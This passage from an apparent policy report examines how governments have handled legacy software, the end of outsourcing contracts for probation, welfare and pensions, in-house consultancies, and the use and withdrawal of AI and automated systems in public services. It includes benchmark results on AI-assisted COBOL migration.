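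Staffing was a problem almost everywhere. Federal money for running unemployment benefits depends largely on the number of claims, and in 2019 unemployment was at its lowest in 50 years, so states entered the crisis with budgets and staff sized for very few claimants.

The websites and staff shortages explain most of the first failures, but the old code did more damage when the rules changed, because it limited what the government could do. Congress wanted to raise benefits quickly, and some legislators would have preferred to replace a fixed share of each person's lost wages. Officials warned that many state systems could not be reprogrammed in time, so Congress added a flat $600 a week for everybody. As a result, many low-paid workers received more than they had earned in their jobs. States also had to set up a new benefit for the self-employed, whom their systems had never covered.

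### Lock-in without a supplier

In a wider review, GAO asked 24 federal agencies to each name the three systems they most needed to modernise. It scored the 69 systems they named on 16 attributes, including age, security and running costs. *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) describes the 11 that scored worst, which were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight used outdated languages, seven had known security weaknesses and four had unsupported hardware or software.

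Only three of the 11 systems had a complete modernisation plan. Two had none, including the oldest, a 60-year-old Defense Department system. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising only three of the ten systems on the 2019 list. In July 2025 GAO asked Congress to consider requiring such plans, but Congress had not acted by February 2026.

The tax and Social Security cases show how a government can be locked in without a supplier. An agency that owns a program has the right to change it, but to do so it needs people who know what the program does and why. It can lose those people through retirement as easily as through outsourcing. Nobody can raise the price of the Master File, so there is no hold-up, but the IRS still has to pay for maintenance, is slow to implement changes to tax rules, and faces a growing risk that the system will fail.

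The price model used earlier for outsourcing helps explain why agencies put up with this. The ten systems on the 2019 list cost about $337 million a year to operate and maintain, or $34 million each on average. At 5% interest, a $2 billion replacement, as much as the IRS had spent by 2024, is equivalent to paying $100 million a year forever. Savings on maintenance would rarely justify that. The case for replacement rests on security and on being able to change the law without waiting for programmers. Those benefits are hard to put in a budget, and most would go to a later administration.

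### What governments have done with AI so far

If AI made replacement much cheaper, that calculation would change. In early 2025 IRS leaders decided to rely more on generative AI to convert old code, and set a goal of finishing most of the modernisation within two years. More than a year later, the IRS had not given GAO details of the plan. One IT employee quoted in the 2026 Government Executive article said managers were "shoving AI at us" although "they don't have the right tools for us yet".

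The IRS reports a much narrower use of AI for the Master File. Its investment plan describes converting six groups of programs from old code to Java, then improving the Java with AI-assisted tools. The agency gives no error rate or estimate of the time saved. GAO concluded in March 2026 that staff cuts and the lack of a plan to close gaps in AI skills had raised the risk that the agency's AI projects would fail.

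The published error rates come mostly from tests outside government. The easiest task is explaining old code. Kalmantic Labs' *LegacyCodeBench* (Nikita and Thiyagarajan, 2026) tested AI models on documenting 200 COBOL programs, and checked their claims about each program's behaviour by running the original. Five models scored 86% to 92% overall, and 89% to 91% on behaviour. Documentation that accurate would greatly help a programmer facing undocumented code, provided she checked the parts that mattered. But running a program reveals only what it does, so even a perfect description of the £3.20 instruction would not mention the promise of 1988.

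Repairing and translating code was harder for the models of early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 18.1% of the COBOL tasks in *Legacy-Bench*, a test by Factory, a company that sells AI coding tools. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the score is out of date. Factory also found that in 97% of failures the AI agent believed it had succeeded, and this finding may hold for longer. Such confident errors force an agency to check everything the tool does, whereas it could plan for a tool that often gave up.

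By October 2026 the results were much better. *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest models mostly passed the company's own COBOL tests. Smith cautions that translation is only half the job, because the new program must also preserve the business rules and the exact arithmetic. Many modern languages store numbers in binary by default and can't represent £0.10 exactly, so a careless translation can produce payments that are a penny out.

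Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) tested models on 40 programs, ten of which they had to move from COBOL to Java. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 69.8% of the grading tests, which the models never saw, at about $46 per program. Vals AI does not list a separate COBOL score, but it can be calculated because the overall score gives the other 30 programs three times the weight. The COBOL score is about 70% for both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a far cheaper model that passed only 37.5% of the tests on modern languages.

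Strong and weak models got the same score, most likely because nearly all of them failed on the same few of the ten programs, or because the tests for those programs were faulty. Vals AI has since replaced this version with one that has revised tests. The 70% is therefore a poor guide to how well the best models translate COBOL.

Vals AI reports that only Claude Fable 5 produced an exact copy in any of the 120 translations between modern languages, and it did so in six. A benefits agency needs something close to an exact copy, because a program that gets 5% of payments wrong would cause a scandal.

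### Why some programs are so much easier to rewrite

Software companies have been rewriting large programs quickly. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, describes moving about 535,000 lines of its code to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. At that pace, one engineer could rewrite 60 million lines in about three and a half years.

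GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the program behind its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that he put the AI bill at about $120,000, or about 15 cents a line. Social Security's $1 billion plan comes to about $17 a line. The comparison is rough because the 15 cents excludes the engineers' pay and the two programs are very different, but it suggests that producing new code would be only a small part of the cost of replacing a benefit system.

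Most of the difference comes from how easily the work can be checked. Bun's developers already had a large collection of automated tests, each of which runs a small piece of JavaScript and compares the result with the right answer. The tests don't depend on the language Bun itself is written in, so the same ones work on the old version and the new. When a test fails, the AI can try again without asking anyone. The developers can also compare Bun with Node.js, an older tool it is designed to imitate. If a bug gets through, users can go back to the previous version while somebody fixes it.

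The invented benefits office has no such collection. It could make one by running the old program on a million past claims and recording what it paid. Programmers often do this, and AI can write and run the tests quickly. But the recorded answers would include the old program's mistakes. It overpays the 6,000 newer claimants in category 7 by £3.20 a week, so a translation that paid them the lawful amount would fail the tests.

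Tests on past claims also miss situations that have not come up yet, and they can miss rare ones. A rule for a claimant who dies during an appeal might apply only twice in ten years. If neither case is in the sample, the tests can pass even if the new program gets that rule wrong.

Agencies can deal with some of this by running the old and new programs on live cases and comparing the results before they switch. The IRS serves about 163 million taxpayers, so if the two programs agreed on 99.9% of accounts, 163,000 would still differ. Examining each one for half an hour would take nearly 50 people a year. AI could shorten that considerably by sorting the differences by cause, since one misread instruction might account for thousands of them. It could also search old statutes and court rulings for the origin of a strange rule, and might well find the 1988 regulation behind the £3.20.

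Someone must then decide what the new program should do about the overpayments. The office could stop them, which would cut the income of 6,000 households, or ask ministers to make the overpayments lawful. It would also have to decide whether to reclaim money that people had already spent. However quickly AI can write the code, officials who know the benefit and have the authority to change it must make those decisions.

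## What happened when governments took back services that deal with the public?

An agency can run old and new software side by side, but this is much harder with a service that depends on people, because the same probation officers or caseworkers would have to staff both versions. Problems during the handover can therefore directly affect the offenders, claimants or pensioners who rely on the service.

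### Probation in England and Wales

Probation officers supervise people who are serving sentences in the community or have left prison. Thirty-five public trusts ran the service until 2014, when the Ministry of Justice dissolved them and divided their work by risk. A new public body, the National Probation Service, supervised the offenders who posed the highest risk of harm. Twenty-one regional companies supervised the rest, and the ministry handed these companies to eight mainly private suppliers in February 2015.

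The ministry wanted the companies to find better ways of preventing reoffending, so it paid them partly by results. The National Audit Office's *Transforming rehabilitation* (2016) estimates these payments at £259 million over the life of the contracts, nearly as much as the £269 million profit the companies had forecast when they bid. Without the payments, they could expect very little profit.

Reoffending figures took two years to arrive, so a company could not quickly find out whether a new idea worked. Even then, nobody could tell how much of a change the company had caused, because housing, jobs and drug treatment also affect reoffending. The companies were also working against a rise in repeat offending. According to the National Audit Office's *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2019), the share of convicted or cautioned adults with at least 15 previous offences rose from 23% to 35% in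 the decade to 2018. By 2016-17, people supervised by 19 of the 21 companies were reoffending significantly more often than in 2011, the baseline year in the contracts. Five of the seven public regions also saw increases, so private management was probably not the main reason.

The ministry had also overestimated how much work there would be. It made the companies bear the risk of lower volumes, but had modelled a fall of only 2%. Two years into the contracts, volumes were between 16% and 48% lower than expected. The companies cut back on investment, and only two delivered the IT innovation they had promised. The ministry was over a year late in providing a link to its computer systems, and paid 17 of the companies £23.1 million in compensation.

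Pilots might have exposed some of these problems, but the ministry ended some early and abandoned others before they began. Clinks (2019), which represents criminal justice charities, reports that the Public Accounts Committee blamed a rush to sign the contracts before the 2015 election.

### The cost of ending the probation contracts

By March 2018 the companies were on course to lose a combined £294 million. The ministry feared that several would go bankrupt. That July it announced that it would end the contracts in December 2020, 14 months early. One supplier, Working Links, collapsed before then, and the ministry moved its staff and services to another company.

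The National Audit Office put the extra payments to the companies at no less than £467 million, but most of that was not a cost of leaving:

- £296 million came from contract changes that the ministry had made earlier to keep the companies going.
- £114.8 million came from limiting what the companies would owe for missing their reoffending targets.
- £43 million paid for better help for people leaving prison.
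- £13.2 million came from technical changes to the payment formula.

The £43 million bought an additional service, so ending the contracts early cost about £128 million. The ministry still expected to pay no more than £2.3 billion in total, instead of the planned £3.7 billion, but it was also getting much less work for its money.

These figures date from before the government decided to take the service back, so the £467 million leaves out the cost of combining the organisations. In March 2019 the ministry was still planning a second round of contracts. In May it decided to move all supervision of offenders to the National Probation Service, as *early message to new justice secretary* (2019) records. In June 2020 it decided to take back unpaid work and rehabilitation courses as well. The combined public service opened in June 2021, about six months later than first planned, and took on more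 than 7,000 of the companies' staff.

### How much of the damage came from outsourcing?

The Institute for Government's *Government is guilty of repeated outsourcing failures* concludes that outsourcing probation "failed on every measure". The companies did worse than the public service that worked alongside them.

| Measure | Private companies | Public service |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly targets met, September 2018 | 53% | 94% |
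| Audits finding that practice mostly or fully met standards | 5 of 37 | 16 of 26 |
| Inspections rating public protection and work on reoffending negatively | 9 of 13 | 3 of 13 |

The comparison is imperfect because the two groups supervised different offenders and had different targets. The public service, unlike the companies, also did not lose money when volumes fell. But the gap is large, and it is consistent with the auditors' findings on the companies' lack of investment. The contracts described the work in so little detail that the ministry struggled to hold a company to account for poor work.

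The part of probation that ministers never outsourced had serious problems too. In August 2018, 11% of posts in the public service were vacant, including 20% in London, and it relied on more than 1,100 temporary staff. Outsourcing can't have directly caused those staffing problems. Other problems came from dividing the work between the public service and the companies. Court reports were sometimes poor, and the public service often did not know what specialist help the companies offered. Two public bodies that divided the work the same way could have had the same problems.

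A separate decision to supervise people who had served less than a year in prison added about 37,000 people to the caseload. It also sent many of them back to prison for breaking the conditions of their release.

Taking probation back ended the division between public and private supervision, but performance then got worse. In October 2025 the National Audit Office reported that the service had met 26% of its targets in 2024-25, down from 50% in 2021-22, and had about a fifth fewer probation officers than it needed. In 2023 the outgoing chief inspector of probation, Justin Russell, called for an independent review of whether to return the service to local control. Returning it would be the third major reorganisation in little more than a decade.

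The second reorganisation is only one possible reason for the decline. The service was also recovering from the pandemic, and from 2024 it had to supervise thousands of prisoners released early because prisons were full. Outsourcing seems to have harmed the quality of the companies' own work most. The first reorganisation created the friction between the two halves of the service, and the second moved an existing staff shortage into one organisation.

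### Indiana cancels its contract with IBM

Outsourcing can also change how the work is done. Before 2007, people in Indiana who applied for food stamps, cash assistance or Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) usually dealt with a caseworker in their county office. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to replace this system with call centres, a website and a central office for scanning documents. About 1,500 state employees moved to IBM's main subcontractor, ACS, but the state's own employees still made the final decisions on who qualified.

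When an applicant sent in documents, the central office scanned them, and the computer system put each remaining task in a queue for the next available worker. No one person was responsible for the whole case. If a document went missing or an applicant missed a telephone interview, the state could reject the application for "failure to cooperate", even when the applicant had sent everything it asked for.

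IBM introduced the system in 12 counties in October 2007 and extended it to 59 of the state's 92 counties in 2008. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks reports that Indiana refused more than a million applications over three years, 54% more than in the previous three. The new system did not cause all of that increase, because a third of the counties never received it and the recession brought in more applications. But Eubanks describes eligible people who lost their benefits over paperwork, including a woman with cancer who missed a telephone appointment because she was in hospital.

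Governor Mitch Daniels, who had championed the project, cancelled it in October 2009, after Indiana had paid IBM about $437 million. The state then introduced a mixed model, one region at a time. It kept the call centres, the website and the scanned documents, but brought back face-to-face help and gave cases to teams in local offices. It also took over the subcontract with ACS, so a private firm still did much of the work, but the state controlled how it was organised.

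The state and IBM sued each other in 2010. In 2012 the trial judge ruled that IBM had not materially breached the contract and awarded it about $52 million, although he wrote that both sides were to blame. Indiana's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that IBM had materially breached the contract. After another trial, a judge assessed the state's damages at about $128 million. The state owed IBM almost $50 million for the subcontracts it had taken over and the equipment it had kept, so IBM had to pay about $78 million. The Supreme Court upheld this in 2019, almost ten years after the cancellation.

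Indiana therefore recovered some of its costs, but only after paying for repairs and a decade of litigation. The award did nothing for people who had gone without food or treatment. The case also showed how poorly the state had defined success. The contract set detailed targets, such as how quickly calls were answered, and broad aims, such as timely and accurate decisions. The judges disagreed about whether IBM had delivered what mattered.

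Texas had already tried something similar in 2005, when it hired a group led by Accenture, a consulting firm, for $899 million over five years to run call centres and process benefit applications. The state planned to close local offices and cut about 2,900 jobs. A pilot around Austin began in January 2006 and went so badly that Texas stopped the expansion within months and ended the contract in March 2007. The group also processed applications for children's health insurance across the state, so families outside the pilot area were affected too.

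Texas could withdraw sooner because its own staff still decided most applications in state offices. But many experienced workers had already left after learning that their jobs would be cut, and the state had to persuade others to stay. Indiana signed its contract with IBM in the same month that Texas decided to scale back Accenture's.

### Civil service pensions under Capita

British ministers have talked about taking back the administration of the civil service pension scheme since the latest change of supplier went wrong, but they have not yet done so. Capita took over from another private firm, MyCSP, on 1 December 2025. The National Audit Office's *Transfer of the Civil Service Pension Scheme to Capita* values the contract at £239 million over seven years.

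The scheme was already struggling. Capita inherited about 90,000 pieces of unfinished work, including some in 15,000 unopened emails. It had promised to automate much of the administration, and six days before the handover its chief executive told the minister responsible, Nick Thomas-Symonds, that this would be Britain's largest AI-enabled pension scheme. But the software for complicated cases was not ready. Capita had prepared for 7,000 calls a day and received 25,000, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), from a joint hearing with another committee that July.

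Capita kept paying existing pensioners on time. The people who suffered were mostly those who had newly retired, become seriously ill or lost a husband or wife. In a February debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Service Pension Scheme* (2026), an MP described late payments, missing lump sums and lost records. At the July hearing, another MP said a terminally ill constituent had asked for a pension quotation in January and died without receiving it. By August the government had lent £22.1 million to more than 3,900 members, about £5,700 each.

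In January the government began sending in about 140 civil servants to help, with another 40 or so working on the recovery elsewhere. Angela MacDonald, the senior tax official in charge, told MPs that the civil servants could do only some of the work because the hardest cases needed "deep pensions expertise". They took on simpler jobs so that Capita's specialists could concentrate on those cases.

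Even with this help, the backlog grew. Between December and the end of June, about 287,000 new pieces of work arrived and the scheme completed around 265,000. That left 111,700 outstanding, about twice the normal level. Capita told MPs it could now process 17,000 cases a week, up from 7,000. New work was arriving at about 9,500 a week, so processing 17,000 would have brought the backlog down to normal by the end of August.

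Capita reported clearing five priority groups by 1 September, but *Civil Service Pension Scheme* (Jameson, 2026), a ministerial statement to Parliament, points out that this covered only cases Capita considered "workable". The remaining cases may therefore have been the hardest.

### From "prime candidate" to no date

At the July hearing, Thomas-Symonds said the contract would be "a prime candidate for insourcing" once the new Public Interest Test applied to it from April 2027. He said he could not do it immediately because the government had neither the technology nor an organisation large enough to run a scheme with 1.7 million members, about 780,000 of whom were receiving pensions. He gave the same reason for not stopping the handover in December. MyCSP's contract was ending, and the competition for the next contract had produced only two credible final bids, from MyCSP and Capita.

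He had found it easier to end another Capita contract, for the Royal Mail pension scheme, which MPs debate in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 22nd April 2026* (2026). Capita had missed nearly all its milestones there too, but nobody yet depended on the company for a monthly pension. A government that wants to cancel a contract easily should do so before the supplier takes over.

In September the junior minister Sally Jameson told Parliament that she was working on a long-term strategy to bring the scheme in-house. By 26 October the government was only "considering" insourcing models and had set no date, according to PCS Merseyside ARMs' *Pensions Crisis Update 28 Oct* (2026), a union account of her next statement. The government had prepared plans in case it terminated the contract, but did not disclose them. The PCS union campaigns for insourcing, so it has a reason to stress the lack of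 progress. Stapleton's *Public Accounts Committee launches probe into civil service pensions crisis* (2026) reports that the committee opened a new inquiry in November.

Simon Hoare, who chairs the other committee, warned that the government would need about two years to build a replacement, during which Capita would have little incentive to improve. But Capita had 85 public sector contracts in July, so abandoning this one could cost it more than the contract is worth.

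*Capita says CSPS issues will hit 2026 profits* (Stapleton, 2026) reports that Capita expects the failures to reduce its 2026 profit by as much as £40 million, which is more than its average yearly income from the contract, about £34 million. The government had withheld £9.9 million by July and wanted Capita to repay the cost of the civil servants, forecast at £12.5 million by April 2027. Capita had offered to pay only from May. Members can claim interest and compensation, but they first had to go without the money they were owed.

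The government had not arranged to measure the benefits it was paying for. The contract had no fixed milestones for digital improvements, according to Westminster Brief's *Civil Service Pensions*. Officials also did not know the full state of the backlog. Capita's chief executive said that about 20 million employment records were missing, incomplete or wrong. He had an interest in blaming the data, but officials agreed that it was poor.

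They did not fully trust Capita's performance figures either, and arguments about the data kept them from settling the monthly deductions for bad service. At the July hearing, the minister put the average telephone wait at about three minutes, while Capita put it at nearly nine. The committee's chair had heard that callers with less urgent cases waited 24 minutes. The figures may describe different periods and calls, but a government can't easily penalise slow service until both sides agree how to measure it.

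### Getting the staff back

Probation is the clearest example of a government recovering a service by transferring staff. Most of the companies' staff could move to the public service and continue supervising offenders, so the government did not have to recruit and train thousands of people before it ended the contracts. But the transfer did not fix the existing staff shortage, and a new probation officer takes at least 15 months to qualify. In 2025, four years after the government took the work back, the National Audit Office reported that the service had underestimated the staff it needed for supervision by about 5,400.

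Indiana used a weaker version of the same approach. It took over the ACS subcontract, which kept the caseworkers in place without the state employing them but left it dependent on ACS. Texas still employed its experienced staff, but it lost many of them by announcing job cuts before the replacement worked. Canada did much the same with its pay advisers.

Transferring staff could also help with civil service pensions. Many of Capita's specialists came from MyCSP and have years of experience with the scheme, so a public body could offer to take them on. PCS wants the government to do this now, which would give ministers direct control of recruitment and training.

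That would not fix the software. Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior official, told MPs that extra people would still "hit a brick wall" if the technology did not work. The government has the right to obtain the scheme's data from Capita. But when an MP asked whether the government could make Capita change its systems so the data would be easier to move, its chief commercial officer could not answer.

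The easiest time to leave the contract may be years away, because its break clause falls in the second half of the term. By then, a public body would probably find fewer specialists from MyCSP to hire.

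## Can governments take back analysis and advice?

Advice looks like the easiest kind of outsourced work to take back. When a consultancy finishes a study of hospital waiting times, the government has no computers, code or bin lorries to buy from it, and no pensioners depend on it for monthly payments. To do the next study itself, a department needs little more than analysts and time.

The difficulties of taking back analysis and advice are less visible. A government can rarely take over the consultants' team, because consultants move to another client when a project ends. It also can't easily tell whether the advice was good. It may take years to show that a forecast was wrong, and a government that follows a recommendation never finds out what the alternative would have achieved. Advice also affects what the government buys next. If a consultant blames a department's problems on poor data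 systems, the department will probably put new ones out to tender.

### Britain's in-house consultancy

The Cabinet Office launched the Government Consulting Hub in May 2021. According to the hub's introductory brochure, the government spent about £1.5 billion a year on outside consultants (Government Consulting Hub, 2022). The hub aimed to reduce that spending, get more value from what remained, and teach civil servants to do consultants' work themselves. Its staff carried out projects for departments and questioned departments' plans to hire consultants, a service they called triage. They also wrote a guide to buying advice, the Consultancy Playbook, and ran an online library so that departments could reuse work the government had already paid for.

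Accounts of the hub's size differ. The National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2025) puts it at 70 to 100 staff. Cat Little of the Cabinet Office told a December hearing of the Public Accounts Committee that it peaked at about 40 (*Governments use of external consultants*, 2025). A trade press article, *Government ditches plan to reduce ‘consulting dependency’*, reports that numbers had fallen to 40 by the time the hub closed, which may explain the discrepancy.

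The hub cost £5.5 million in total and saved departments an estimated £4.3 million, according to *Government Consulting Hub*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Quin, 2023). The hub calculated its savings by comparing its own fees with a consultancy's rate card. The £4.3 million is therefore what departments saved after paying for its projects, so the £1.2 million difference between the two figures is not a loss. The estimate does not deduct the yearly levy that departments paid towards the playbook, the library and training.

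The estimate also assumes that departments would otherwise have hired consultants for all of these projects at the listed rates. A department saved less if it would have negotiated a discount, and nothing if it would have gone without the project.

Even if the estimate is right, the hub saved only about 0.15% of what the government spent on consultants. In the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *The work of the Cabinet Office* (2024), another hearing transcript, Little's predecessor Alex Chisholm put that spending at about £1.6 billion in 2021-22 and £1.2 billion in 2022-23.

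### Why the hub closed

The Cabinet Office closed the hub on 31 January 2023, after less than two years. The National Audit Office attributes the closure to a drive to cut civil service numbers. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament, a minister instead presented the closure as a sign of progress, because the hub's services were mature enough to move elsewhere. The first explanation is more convincing, because Little gave it too and because the hub's staff counted towards the civil service headcount while outside consultants did not.

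At the same time, the government stopped requiring Cabinet Office approval for consultancy contracts worth more than £600,000 or lasting over nine months (Dunton, 2024, *Chisholm admits in-house Crown Consultancy project was 'too difficult'*). Departments lost an alternative to consultants just as consultants became easier to hire. In defence of the change, Little said that the Cabinet Office had usually seen the contracts too late to do anything but approve them.

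Chisholm called the hub an experiment and said a small team had struggled to match the range of government's work. He thought triage had been the hub's most valuable service. Triage moved to the government's central buying agency, while the in-house consulting and the library ended. Little told MPs that the evidence on the hub was mixed and that the hub had not lasted long enough to judge.

More specialised teams have survived. The Complex Transactions Team, 39 people who advise on difficult contracts, has done 13 pieces of work for the energy department that would probably have gone to consultants in the past. Germany has had a state-owned consultancy since 2008, and it employs more than 900 people. In-house advice can evidently last, but it is easy to abandon, since no public service stopped when the British hub closed.

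### Britain's target of halving consultancy spending

In 2024 a new British government promised to halve spending on consultants, which it expected would save £550 million. Little told MPs in December 2025 that departments were on track. The government measures the saving by comparing the consultancy spending in departments' annual reports, so the result depends on what departments count as consultancy. The Cabinet Office defines it as temporary advice from people outside the department's own structure, but one contract may cover advice, routine professional services and temporary staff.

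The National Audit Office compared four sources for government consultancy spending in 2022-23 and found totals from £1.34 billion to £2.23 billion. The difference is larger than the saving the government wants to make. The Ministry of Defence had recorded one large contract mainly as consultancy when most of it was professional services. Correcting an entry like that reduces recorded consultancy spending without saving any money. A Treasury official told a committee of MPs that spending on professional services and temporary staff was falling too, which suggests that the reduction is not just relabelling. But in March 2026 the committee described the government as "unconcerned at the many and obvious inaccuracies in its own data", according to the Global Government Forum's *UK government will struggle to meet pledge to cut consultancy spending*.

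### Australia's larger effort

Australia's Labor government, elected in 2022, began by counting the people who worked for the public service without being employed by it. The finance minister, Gallagher (2023), announced that in 2021-22 they were equivalent to 53,900 full-time workers, alongside 144,300 public servants. Few were advisers. About 69% of the spending on this workforce went to outsourced service providers, which did work such as cleaning and security.

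A scandal strengthened the case for using fewer consultants. A tax partner at PwC, one of the Big Four accounting and consulting firms, advised the Australian Treasury on laws against tax avoidance by multinational companies. He had signed confidentiality agreements but shared what he learned with colleagues, who used it to seek business from companies the laws would affect. The leak became public in early 2023, and PwC sold its government consulting business that year for one Australian dollar.

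The scandal concerned a breach of trust, and the advice may have been good. The Treasury wanted someone who knew how multinationals arrange their taxes, and many such experts work for firms that multinationals also pay. A government can avoid this conflict of interest only by employing such experts itself or by checking closely what its advisers do for other clients. A Senate inquiry called for major changes to consulting contracts, but the government rejected most of its recommendations in January 2026, according to an article reposted by the blog Media Dragon (2026).

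The government responded in October 2023 with the *APS Strategic Commissioning Framework*, which requires public servants to do the core work of the public service. The Australian National Audit Office lists tasks that agencies must not outsource, including writing cabinet submissions, drafting legislation and leading policy development. Agencies should also bring back cost-benefit analysis and contract management, the skills a department needs to judge outside advice.

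### What Australia saved

By the end of the government's first term in 2025, agencies had converted 11,800 external roles into public service jobs. The government reported savings of A$5.3 billion (Department of Finance, *Report on the 2023-24 Audit of Employment*, 2025). That total combines lower spending on external labour with cuts to other non-wage expenses, such as travel. The department does not break the total down or show whether the new employees' pay has been subtracted. The opposition Liberal Party of Australia (2026) argues that the government has merely redirected the money.

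An agency that replaces contractors with employees can save much less than it cuts from supplier spending. If a contractor costs A$300,000 a year and the employee who replaces them costs A$180,000 (both invented figures), supplier spending falls by A$300,000 but the agency saves only A$120,000. Australian agencies planned to cut supplier spending on core work by A$527 million in 2024-25, and the Australian Public Service Commission (2024) said that this was "not a saving" because the agencies would have to pay staff to do the work.

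The second audit found external labour equivalent to 21,970 full-time workers in 2023-24, at a cost of A$6 billion. The 21,970 can't be compared directly with the earlier 53,900, because the second audit left out the outsourced service providers and agencies had become better at reporting the rest. Consultants accounted for only 9% of the A$6 billion. Most of the money went on contractors and agency workers whom public servants supervised, so most of the 11,800 conversions probably had little to do with independent advice.

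The Department of Finance's *Use of consultants* (2026) measures this more directly. The value of consultancy contracts rose 4.8% after 2021-22, which is a fall after inflation, while the value of all government contracts rose 33%. Contracts of every kind with the Big Four fell 51%. Some of that fall is probably due to PwC's sale, which moved much of its government work to a new firm, Scyne Advisory. In those cases the government changed supplier rather than taking the work back.

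Australia also created its own in-house consultancy, Australian Government Consulting, in 2023. By July 2025 it had 32 staff and had completed almost 30 projects. Its head said that these had displaced almost A$7 million of outside work, according to an article reposted by Media Dragon (2025). That figure estimates what agencies would have paid for the outside work, without subtracting the unit's own costs, whereas the British hub's £4.3 million was the difference between two sets of fees. Brookes, in *Government’s in-house consultants race to self sufficiency*, reports that the Australian unit had received A$10.9 million of public money since 2023 and at first charged agencies nothing. On those figures, the unit cost more in its first two years than the work it replaced, although some of the money went on setting it up.

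Progress in bringing core work back in-house may be slowing. The CPSU's *Union slams 'letting agencies off the hook' as labour hire contracts soar* criticises agencies for setting fewer and smaller targets. The Public Service Commission replied that this was to be expected because most agencies now outsource very little core work. The national auditors are examining how well the framework has worked.

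### Do consultants weaken the governments that hire them?

*The Big Con* (2023), by the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington, argues that the organisational forgetting described earlier keeps governments dependent on consultants. A government that hands difficult work to consultants becomes less able to do the next project or to judge who should, so it hires consultants again. The firms profit from this dependence and lose little if their advice fails. Mazzucato and Collington also think that consultants' fees often reflect the appearance of expertise more than actual expertise. They do not oppose all outside advice, but they want governments to rebuild their own skills and make consultants disclose conflicts of interest.

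Chisholm said that giving consultants the most exciting work could also affect officials' morale and their willingness to stay. He was responding to MPs who had reminded him of a former minister's remark that consultants had "infantilised" the civil service.

Defenders of consultancy reply that it fills gaps which are temporary or too specialised to justify permanent staff. The British energy department spent £160 million on consultants in a year, partly for advice on carbon capture and on financing Sizewell C, a nuclear power station. A government that rarely finances nuclear power stations would have little work for such specialists between projects. Departments also told the National Audit Office that pay limits and hiring restrictions made it hard to recruit skilled people. If so, they hire consultants because they already lack skilled staff.

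In the auditors' survey, 86% of officials said consultants' contribution was valuable. But only 48 people answered, and they worked in commercial teams or were responsible for hiring consultants. Officials who could no longer recognise poor advice might also have called it valuable.

In a 2019 study, Ian Kirkpatrick and colleagues followed about 120 English hospital trusts over four years and found that higher spending on consultants was associated with lower efficiency. This fits the argument of *The Big Con*, but hospitals in difficulty may also be more likely to call in consultants.

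To tell whether using consultants weakens departments or is only a symptom of weakness, researchers would need to compare departments that started with similar skills but used consultants to different degrees for reasons unrelated to those skills. A hiring freeze that affected only some departments might create such a difference. If consultants cause the weakness, the departments that relied on them more should later be worse at doing the same work themselves. Otherwise, the departments should remain about equally capable.

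Repeat purchases would also be informative, because a department with a temporary gap should stop buying that kind of advice once the gap is filled, while one that buys it every year has a permanent need that its own staff could probably meet. But the British government records only what it spends on consultants, not how it uses them, so it can't check this. Both sides could be right, since a pay cap might create the first gap and years of consultancy might then keep it open.

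### Losing the ability to judge analysis

Suppose the invented benefits office starts buying forecasts of how many households will claim. Its own analysts used to make these forecasts and learned that claims rise a few months after rents do, so they would question a forecast that ignored rents. Their successors, who have never made a forecast, can check that one arrives on time but might not notice that it ignores rents.

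If four of the 20 pieces of analysis the office buys each year contain a serious mistake, the former analysts might have caught three and their successors only one. The number of recorded mistakes would then fall from three a year to one, and the consultants would seem to be improving, even though the number of mistakes reaching ministers had risen from one to three.

A badly run service eventually produces complaints, but poor analysis may lead only to a policy that works less well than another would have. A department can therefore lose its analytical ability without anyone noticing. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in government, but the Post Office was in a similar position when it had to accept Fujitsu's assurances about Horizon.

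The same arithmetic would apply if an AI model wrote the 20 pieces of analysis. Little told MPs that people would always have to apply judgment when using AI tools. Officials develop much of that judgment by doing analysis themselves, so a department that has bought its analysis for ten years may have few people left with the judgment it needs.

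## What happened when governments withdrew AI and automated systems?

US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, five times as many as in 2023. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Brookings, took the count from the inventories agencies publish each year. Forty-one agencies contributed, and in 445 cases they said AI was the main basis for decisions with serious consequences.

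Many of these uses would be easy to end. Nearly 60% of those with a known stage of development were pilots or had not started, and an agency can usually drop a pilot because its staff are still doing the work. Withdrawing a system in full operation is harder, and contractors had helped to build 72% of those whose origin the agencies disclosed. The government is also hiring few people who could take over from the contractors. Between the start of 2025 and the study's publication in April 2026, it advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

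The inventories are a poor measure of how much agencies depend on AI, and they don't show how many agencies could still do their work if the AI stopped. A chatbot for ten lawyers and a program that screens every benefit claim each count as one use. Agencies decide what to report, the lists leave out the AI that DOGE introduced, and the Defense Department does not have to list its individual uses.

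### Sixty-one cancelled systems

The Data Justice Lab, a research group at Cardiff University, carried out the widest search for withdrawn systems. In *Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems* (2022), Joanna Redden and colleagues identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Their uses included predicting which children were at risk, looking for benefit fraud and directing police patrols.

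Agencies most often withdrew a system because they doubted it worked well enough, which was a factor in about half the cases. Protests, critical news reports and lawsuits also contributed, often in combination. In 2020, for instance, a Dutch court stopped SyRI, which combined government records to look for welfare fraud, because it violated the right to privacy.

Illinois stopped using a child protection tool in 2017. The tool had estimated that more than 4,000 children each had at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury, yet it failed to flag some children who later died. The state could drop it easily because its caseworkers had never stopped assessing children themselves. Hackney council gave up a similar tool two years later, when poor data kept it from producing useful warnings.

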